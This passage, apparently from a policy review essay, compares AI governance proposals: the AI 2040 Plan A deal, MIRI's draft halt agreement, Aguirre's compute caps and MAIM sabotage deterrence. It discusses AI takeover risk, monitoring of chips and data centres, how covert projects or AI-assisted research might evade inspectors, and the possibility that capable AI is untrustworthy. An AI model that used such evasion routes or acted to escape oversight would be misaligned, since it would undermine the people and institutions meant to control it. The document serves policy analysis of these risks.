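*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the plan, replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. Researchers will learn more about alignment every year that the deal lasts, so an explosion in 2040 could be faster and safer than one in 2030, and nobody would have to run it at full speed. This answer is fair for the later years but weaker for 2033, when compute would have grown a hundredfold and researchers would have had only three years to use it.

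### The threat to destroy data centres

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, and Davidson raised it while commenting on a draft. Its safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country threatens to destroy the other's chips if the other breaks the deal. After the plan came out, Dan Hendrycks pointed out that he had proposed something similar with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025, and the project promised to credit them.

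To make the threat credible, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If the United States tried to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, China would destroy them first. Because the targets are machines, carrying out the threat need not kill many people. Canadians might still object. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Zvi Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, could not see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because Canada is a soft target.

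Davidson has three doubts. The first is whether the other side would notice a violation in time. If the explosion takes days, an inspector who needs several days to detect the violation may be too late. By then, the cheat may have copied its new model to a safe place and have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.

He also doubts that the other side could destroy the chips quickly enough, since the cheating country could send troops to defend its data centres or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. A third power would make enforcement harder still. If Europe, for example, reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

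His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Plan A needs a government to strike first when it detects cheating, even though the other side would then destroy its data centres too, so the same fear would discourage it from enforcing the deal.

The damage would also be enormous. A cheat with chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild its data centres, so the other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would leave it in a much weaker position than before. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserve of chips that each country stores out of the other's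 reach.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear sign of a dangerous advance in AI. A government would have to rely on a panel of experts who often disagree. It might also use the threat for other purposes. China could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if it came to depend on them less than the United States did.

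Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but it would make ambiguous evidence more dangerous, because a false alarm could destroy most of two economies before anyone checked it.

### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. If the deal later broke down, nobody would have a vast stock of chips to use in a race.

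He concedes that this has two serious drawbacks. The first is that developers with little compute may have to use smaller models that reason in a form nobody can read. With plenty of compute, they can get high performance from very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. The second is that better software is more likely to leak to covert projects. Governments could reduce the leakage by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips.

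Readers of Forethought's newsletter objected that software is less predictable than hardware, because someone might discover a method that needs far less data or compute. They also thought software would be harder to govern. But Plan A requires governing software too, since the plan works only if regulators hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows.

One reader of the project's announcement imagined how regulators might do this. In the reader's scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about making its model more pleasant to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become more capable. The American agency's 200 staff are busy with complaints about bias and an ocean data centre that harms fish, and by the time they contact India, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, the agency asks the president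 to press other leaders over a technical score that few of them understand. The reader expected such a system to slow progress by at most a factor of two, and was much more confident that governments could control chips and factories. Another participant guessed that strict limits on the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even while algorithms improved.

Both sides of this debate appeal to reversibility. The AI Futures Project argues that governments can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. For Davidson, reversibility means that governments can change their policy. If they start by limiting chips and find that the resulting software is unsafe, they can allow more chips, though building them will take time. If they start by building chips and find that inspectors cannot detect cheating, they have to destroy data centres and factories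 that have become hugely valuable, and the owners will resist. Davidson is not sure which route is safer overall, but he would start by limiting chips because governments could still change course later.

That seems right as long as nobody knows whether the threat of mutual destruction would work. The project now invites others to write a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, and acknowledges that this version would be easier to enforce.

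### How dangerous the default course is

Whether the tinder is worth the risk depends on what would happen without a deal. Let r be the chance of catastrophe on the default course, h the chance if the deal holds, and b the chance if it breaks down. The plan is safer than the default as long as the chance of a breakdown is below

(r − h) / (b − h).

Suppose h is 5%, and b is 90% because an explosion after a breakdown would be very fast. The table shows how likely a breakdown can be before the plan does more harm than good.

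| Risk on the default course | Highest acceptable chance of a breakdown |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 45% | 47% |
| 75% | 82% |
| 90% | 100% |

Davidson uses 10% as an example of an optimistic view, in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway. Someone with this view should be very reluctant to accept Plan A, because the plan would remove the shortage. The other three figures come from people who co-wrote the plan. Hamamoto reports that Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race at 55%, Lifland at 25% and Daniel Kokotajlo at 10%.

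The project thinks the deal has roughly a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading by 2040, according to a member's comment on Mowshowitz's survey. With the invented values of h and b, that chance would make the plan clearly worthwhile by Lifland's and Kokotajlo's estimates and slightly harmful by Greenblatt's. Greenblatt nevertheless supports the plan, and the project's own estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A range from 70% to 81%. Its members evidently expect a breakdown to be less disastrous than the table assumes. If several years of safety research brought b below r, the plan would be safer than the default no matter how likely a breakdown was.

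People who expect no superintelligence for decades have no reason to want the plan. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with them, says they should oppose it openly.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

1a3orn objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor and destroy each other's chips, but hardly explains how they would decide what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

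Most international agreements try to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. 1a3orn suspects that Plan A has no procedure because none would satisfy both sides. The two countries can deadlock if only they vote, and neither will want to give other countries the deciding vote.

In the comments, the project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. It thought that even its loose version, with open research and a mutual threat, would be better than the present situation. 1a3orn answered that the looseness makes the deal harder to accept, because each government would be trading an uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger of a rival able to cripple its economy. The project's reply shows at most that the world would be better off with the deal, and doesn't answer 1a3orn's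 question about why anybody would sign it.

The United States and China may also struggle to agree on terms. Some critics in Mowshowitz's survey expect China to accept equality but not permanent second place, and the United States to insist on staying ahead. If they are right about both countries, no deal would be acceptable to both. Mowshowitz agrees that finding one would be difficult, but observes that many agreements looked impossible until an emergency made them attractive. The plan also caps the number of robots, and *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this cap to be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no obvious formula for dividing the quota.

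China may also see no need for a deal. The project expects Beijing to sign because it is losing the race and fears what the United States would do after winning. 1a3orn points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and may doubt that a few months' lead in AI would decide anything. The project accepts that its argument would be weaker if China caught up, but says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

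This reply is only partly reassuring, because a deal needs both countries to agree at the same time, and the country that is ahead has the least reason to sign. Trump has already refused to work with China on AI for that reason. An agreement is most likely when both governments are frightened of AI itself, or when neither knows who is ahead.

A reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario examines the separate interests of the American president, Congress and companies but treats China as a single actor. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer and open the work of Chinese regulators to the public. Both changes could weaken the Chinese leaders whose agreement the plan needs. How the Communist Party would likely view such a deal is among the questions the project would like others to study.

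Other critics worry about what the signatories would do to their own citizens. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the monitoring equipment would give states the means for deep repression. The project answers that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that open research would let the public see what officials see. This answer is more convincing about monitoring how models are trained than how they are used. As 1a3orn says, if most of the economy runs on AI, whoever can read its inputs and outputs can read nearly everything. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run privately.

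### Who gains if the deal fails

The deal would also narrow America's lead over China. Davidson puts the pre-deal split of compute at 80% American, 8% Chinese and 12% everyone else's. By 2040 in the scenario, the split is 35%, 20% and 45%. China would go from a tenth of the American total to more than half, and it would have access to every published algorithm. If the deal then broke down and neither side destroyed the other's chips, China would enter the new race in a much stronger position than it has today. If the two sides did destroy each other's chips, China would fall back to a tenth of the American total but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator.

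He does not think this settles the matter, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would like a variant that preserves more of the American advantage, but near-equality is a large part of what China would get from signing. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which suits the country that is losing. A version that kept China at a tenth of American compute would leave the United States safer if the deal failed, but China would be much less likely to sign it.

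### Changes since July

The AI Futures Project has since put more weight on what the United States could do alone. In August 2026 it suggested that the country might start with domestic regulation and later extend it into an international agreement, whereas in the scenario the agreement comes first. Among the options Hamamoto describes, regulators could require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers and on safety work, or let them automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A one-page summary for policymakers, published in September, kept the threat to destroy data centres but described it more plainly, as self-destruct switches.

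On 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly. By the project's estimate of how compute affects speed, a fivefold cut would make an intelligence explosion take about three and a half times as long, for example three and a half years instead of one. This would not require China to sign an agreement.

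The change of emphasis also fits Kokotajlo's timeline. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, but in the scenario the president does not approach China until 2029. If Kokotajlo is right, a government that follows the plan's calendar has about a 50% chance of starting too late.

If the United States slowed down alone, it would use up its lead over China. The project argues that China would slow down too, because it would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. But if copying explains only a small part of Chinese progress, China would pull ahead within the first year.

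## The case for a halt

Under Plan A, companies would resume training better models after about a year, and AI would match the best human experts by 2035. Supporters of a halt think this is far too dangerous. They want nobody to train more capable general AI until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, even if that takes decades. They argue that if a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it, then no country would gain by building it first, whatever its rivals believe.

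The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has shifted from technical AI safety to policy. They think developers will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at everything.

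### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries, and either of the two could veto its decisions. The MIRI team considers both essential. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

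The draft limits the number of computing operations that go into training a model. It counts them in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic sums that a chip performs:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
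- Smaller runs need no permission.

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025, so the first limit is below what companies had already used. The MIRI team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

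Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspectors. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The MIRI team thinks data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The coalition could cap production so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead.

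Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. If anyone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft borrows much from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted since 1970 and has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty, and the MIRI team considers even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The agreement would therefore have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

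### Better algorithms on fewer chips

The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would help developers evade inspectors. The MIRI team says that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks limits on chips would fail without a research ban. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. If the ban slowed progress tenfold, the limit would take about 25 years to fall that far.

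Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of progress. A new kind of AI that needed few chips could make the inspections useless.

The MIRI team thinks the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. But AI now does some of the research too, and the draft leaves existing models running. Someone could use one for banned work, and interviews with human researchers might not reveal it.

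The draft says the world should stop before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI research, because otherwise regulators would also have to control how people run models, not just how they train them, which would be more invasive. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, an agreement signed today would probably need some controls on how people run models.

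### Assumptions and costs

Several other assumptions separate the draft from milder plans:

- Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so governments cannot safely wait and pause later.
- Developers cannot count on AI to solve alignment for them. Early systems may be too weak to help, and stronger ones may be untrustworthy.
- Defences will not keep up with every new threat. Biological weapons, for example, may be much easier to make than to defend against.
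- Hidden chips are dangerous in absolute numbers, even if they are a tiny share of the world's total. Inspectors therefore have to find old chips as well as track new ones.

The second assumption is the most important difference from Plan A, which relies on AI to do most of the safety research.

The MIRI team concedes that a halt would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, and give up the American lead. Verification could also leak secrets. Inspectors would see the code and data for every training run they approve, though they could not take copies away.

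The paper also concedes that a halt carries some authoritarian risk, because governments would track researchers and gather chips into monitored sites. It argues that the present course is worse, since an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This argument fits oddly with the paper's doubt that anyone will align a superintelligence soon. It should matter most to readers who are optimistic about alignment, but they might prefer laws against concentrated power to a halt.

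### Aguirre's higher ceiling

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would allow much larger models. He defines AGI more narrowly than usual, as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to prevent AGI and superintelligence but encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or stays under guaranteed human control. A superhuman Go program is one example, because it can only play Go.

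Aguirre would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. He would also cap a model's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. If research continued and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the MIRI limit would permit in a little over six years roughly what Aguirre's cap would permit now.

He accepts that compute caps probably won't prevent AGI unless they are quite low, and relies on liability and licensing to prevent it. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This gives companies a reason to build tools, but it may not deter a government from building AGI for its own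 armed forces.

Chips could help enforce the caps by running only with a regularly renewed licence. They could also show where they are. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time a chip takes to respond to a message limits how far it can be from the sender.

Aguirre calls the contest between the United States and China "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". If people lose control of AI, the Chinese Communist Party loses control of China, so Beijing has its own reason not to race. He points out that armies have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But cloned soldiers would take about 18 years to grow up, and AI offers military advantages much sooner.

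### Four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, compares a halt with three other courses. In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In a light-touch world, much like today's, private companies lead development with little regulation. Under the threat of sabotage, countries slow rival projects by threatening to attack them. The agenda rates the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each course.

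| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

It describes a halt as the most credible way to avoid extinction because each of the other courses carries at least one high risk. A national project, for example, has to keep its lead, avoid a war, align its AI and prevent a seizure of power at home, and failing at any of these could be catastrophic.

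These ratings are the MIRI team's judgements, and they appear to assume that the halt works. The agenda lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but a failed halt could turn into a national project or a light-touch world, with the high risks of either. A fair comparison would include the chance of the halt failing in this way.

The agenda makes a stronger case for what it calls an off switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. A government can build one without deciding to use it. Even people who expect alignment to be easy might want one in case they are wrong. But building it would require some of the monitoring that critics dislike.

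### How long, and for what

The MIRI draft would keep its limits in place, potentially for decades, until alignment researchers have a long record of solving problems and broadly agree on what works. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the next systems. The MIRI team accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but would rather prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

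The AI Futures Project calls its version of a halt Plan S, for "shut it all down". Lifland describes the project's preferred version as a stop of at least three to five years, followed by slower progress to expert-level AI and then superintelligence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, the project is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because it expects such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for.

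Lifland thinks that if a deal collapses after three years, the world will be better off having spent them on safety research with steadily improving AI, as under Plan A, than having halted AI development. Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future that he has seen, but expects people who use AI for alignment research to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He hopes that an attempt at Plan A would at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The dispute is mostly about whether AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. A halt would give up any such research, while Plan A would take large risks for very little if AI can't do it.

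A halt may not last long enough to work. Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance that an international deal collapses or badly weakens within five years, and guesses that the chance would be higher under Plan S. If half of the remaining deals failed every ten years, only one in eight would last thirty years. Lifland does see one clear advantage in Plan S, which is that its simpler first phase makes regulators less likely to let AI advance too fast by mistake.

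A long halt also prolongs exposure to other dangers that, according to *Introducing Plan A*, advanced AI might help to prevent. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics add 0.2 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe, a thirty-year halt would add about six. The halt would still be worthwhile for someone who expects it to cut the risk from AI from 50% to 10%, but not for someone who expects a cut from 10% to 5%.

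A hidden project has more to gain when everyone else has stopped. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, a member of the AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project under Plan A would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Algorithms usually improve threefold a year, which would make up for that gap in about three years. A small secret team working at a quarter of that pace would need about twelve. Under a halt, its AI would then match the best in the world and any further progress would put it ahead, whereas under Plan A, legal AI systems would be far ahead of it by then.

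But a halt also slows down anyone who cheats, because they have no new published algorithms to copy and no expert-level AI to misuse. The project estimates that under Plan A, there is about a 10% chance that a covert effort reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040. A member of the project says it isn't obvious whether a halt would make matters better or worse.

### Political will

The MIRI team admits that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to agree to a halt, but believes that leaders who understood the danger would act. The behaviour of AI company heads casts some doubt on this. The draft quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, yet he is still building AI. The MIRI team's explanation is that companies are in a race that none can stop alone. This is plausible, but governments are in a race too, so leaders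 need to trust the inspections as well as fear the technology. The draft suggests starting with easier steps, such as transparency measures, and building up to the full agreement.

A halt may be easier to win support for than Plan A in one respect, because "train nothing new" is a simpler rule than a ceiling that regulators keep raising. In the LessWrong discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant argues that recent political momentum favours Plan S. Some supporters compare it to the ban on human cloning, although cloning never had an industry worth trillions of dollars behind it.

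### Whether a halt would ever end

Scott Alexander fears that a society that blocks technological progress for too long becomes pessimistic and quarrelsome, and may never recover. Aguirre replies that tools can provide much of what people want from AI, and that people can usually still get a postponed benefit later, whereas extinction is permanent. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real harm, which would fall mostly on people who die waiting for them.

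The halt in the MIRI draft is meant to be temporary, but the voting rules make it hard to end. The United States and China must both agree to raise the limits, so whichever is more cautious, or benefits more from the halt, can keep the limits in place indefinitely. The other country could wait or leave, and if it left, the race would resume whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

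## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A halt works only if the United States and China both agree to it and keep agreeing on its terms. Supporters of deterrence think countries can restrain each other without a signed agreement. They argue that no country will try to dominate the world through AI if it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

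### A standoff that may already exist

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". If that state lost control of its AI, everyone else would be in danger too. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do so fairly easily, through anything from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. They conclude that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, whether or not anyone has announced it.

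An unmanaged standoff is dangerous because a frightened government might strike early or on bad intelligence, so most of the paper's advice is about making the standoff steadier. It recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke sabotage and agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts mildly enough for the other side to back down. It also recommends that they build data centres far from cities and eventually open them to inspection. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney points out that the proposal combines a prediction that states will sabotage each other's projects with a recommendation to build a stable order on that basis. A reader can accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation.

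Two other policies go with MAIM. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, who have no data centres to threaten. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

Nonproliferation and deterrence require different levels of security. A developer needs strong defences to keep weights from criminals, but MAIM works only while rival states can still sabotage the project. Delaney therefore lists stopping short of the highest grade of cybersecurity among the measures a supporter of MAIM might favour. By contrast, Amodei, who wants to keep the lead, would have developers defend themselves against the most capable thieves.

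### What has to be true

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions taken from deterrence theory. Together with the objections of other critics, they come down to this:

- Rivals can see what a project is doing.
- Both sides know which step would provoke sabotage.
- Rivals have time to act between that step and a decisive advantage.
- Sabotage sets the project back for long enough to matter.
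- The project's backers believe the threat, and fear it more than they want the prize.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but a rival cannot tell from seeing one what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and a model can gain abilities after training when people find better ways to use it, so even a spy who had read all of a company's internal memos could misjudge its progress.

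Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state has to detect a violation before it can punish one, but under this proposal it has to threaten punishment before it can detect anything. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI thinks that would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

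The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved. Developers are more likely to reach that line gradually than on a particular day. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, they have begun to approach it, and a rival would struggle to decide when an attack was justified.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result. Both examples show that vague threats can deter. But 1a3orn's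 objection to Plan A applies here too, because a dangerous advance in AI gives no sign as clear as a blackout or an aircraft over a border.

### Time and lasting damage

Critics have suggested that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". But the usable time is shorter than that. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack. A rival must therefore notice the recursion, decide that the evidence is good enough to risk a war, and act before the project can defend itself, which could be well before it can dominate anyone.

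Data centres are vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. But the sites were within Iran's reach, and Iran was fighting the United States rather than trying to stop an AI project. Crippling a great power's AI industry at home would be a much larger undertaking. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

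Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would not need to destroy so much. They argue that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and that a developer that tried to protect all of this would fall behind. MIRI expects developers to recover from the delays that sabotage causes. The MIRI essay's author has played tabletop exercises, though only a handful by the author's own account, in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed both countries without stopping either.

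Better algorithms will weaken the threat over time. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training costs for a given capability fall threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could then train it at a site no rival knew about. *Against racing to AGI* points out a different problem. If projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals would have only missiles left, without the milder steps lower on the escalation ladder.

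### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Mazarr objects that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas under MAIM states enforce the rules by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say they drew the parallel with nuclear deterrence mainly as a teaching aid. Treating MAIM as pre-emption answers some objections. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states could reliably retaliate or even tell who had attacked them, but pre-emption requires neither.

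The Iranian precedent is of limited help because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided any major direct conflict. A conventional strike could also be mistaken for a nuclear one, since the United States seems to have no way of knowing whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carries a conventional warhead. The reader who made the calculation about training costs also recalls that the United States passed up its chance to launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack on Moscow, which the mathematician John von Neumann had advised to make a later nuclear war less likely. This record makes quiet sabotage between great powers much more plausible than open strikes.

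Quiet sabotage may not deter, however. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Let G be what a state gains by succeeding rather than giving up, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and C any extra cost that an attempt brings if sabotage stops it. Trying is worthwhile if

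(1 − q) × G > q × C.

If C is zero, the state should try unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works half the time, C has to be at least as large as G to deter the state, and G may be dominance over the world. Even if sabotage works 90% of the time, C has to be at least a ninth of G. The threat therefore works only if sabotage is almost sure to succeed or if the punishment extends well beyond the AI project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and considers such broad punishment far more likely to lead to war.

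Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that will not be deterred. Such a state has to spend money on protection and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Its refusal to negotiate also reveals its intentions. This is all plausible, but slowing a race that is already happening is a more modest achievement than preventing one.

### Who would risk a war

The threat also has to make sense for the country that carries it out. Suppose it believes that a rival's project has a probability p of producing a decisive advantage, that a strike has a probability s of preventing this, that domination would cost it L, and that it expects the strike to cost W in retaliation and war. It should strike if

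p × s × L > W.

If L is 100, s is 0.5 and W is 20, a government should strike only if p is above 40%. If it puts p at 10%, it won't strike, and a rival that knows this can ignore its threats. A government that puts p at 70% has reason to strike even if its rival hasn't crossed any agreed line. MAIM is stable only between these cases, where a government is worried enough for others to believe its threat but still expects the threat to deter its rival without a strike.

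A government also has a reason to act now if it expects a decisive breakthrough next spring and thinks the target will soon be better defended. If it expects AGI in the 2040s, it can wait for better intelligence.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines these pressures. The newsletter Import AI infers from it that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, because the danger of preventive attack depends on what they believe about AI. The results of a RAND wargame are consistent with this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its normal procedures. A MAIM regime would most need those procedures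 at that point, to check whether the intelligence was right.

Mazarr thinks such a moment will probably never come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single advance gives one country absolute power. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If so, war is less likely, but China also has little reason to threaten American projects, and the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe barely exists yet. Russia may be different. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Its rivals could hardly deter such a country by threatening an AI project it does not have.

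Delaney has put numbers on the prediction, taking China as the country that makes the threat:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

These probabilities multiply to about 25%. The reader who recalled von Neumann's advice put the figure at about 60% for low-level sabotage, mostly cyberattacks, but only 17% for extreme measures. Another reader thought 70% was too high for the first claim because elderly party leaders would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology firms would always assure them that they were only slightly behind. The numbers are guesses, but the gap between 60% and 17% fits the rest of the evidence. Persistent low-level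 sabotage is fairly likely, and it would probably cause a delay of a few years at most.

### Washington considers intervention

In August 2026 American policy analysts took up the idea in a more one-sided form. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI hazards, says that the report suggests military strikes and that critics widely called this reckless.

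Such an exercise could be valuable even to opponents of strikes, because it might show officials how poor their intelligence would be. But it would not create a MAIM regime, which would require Washington to tell Beijing which projects it would attack and to accept that Beijing might attack American ones. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and the weaker that link is, the harder it is to justify risking a war.

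### Deterrence and negotiated limits

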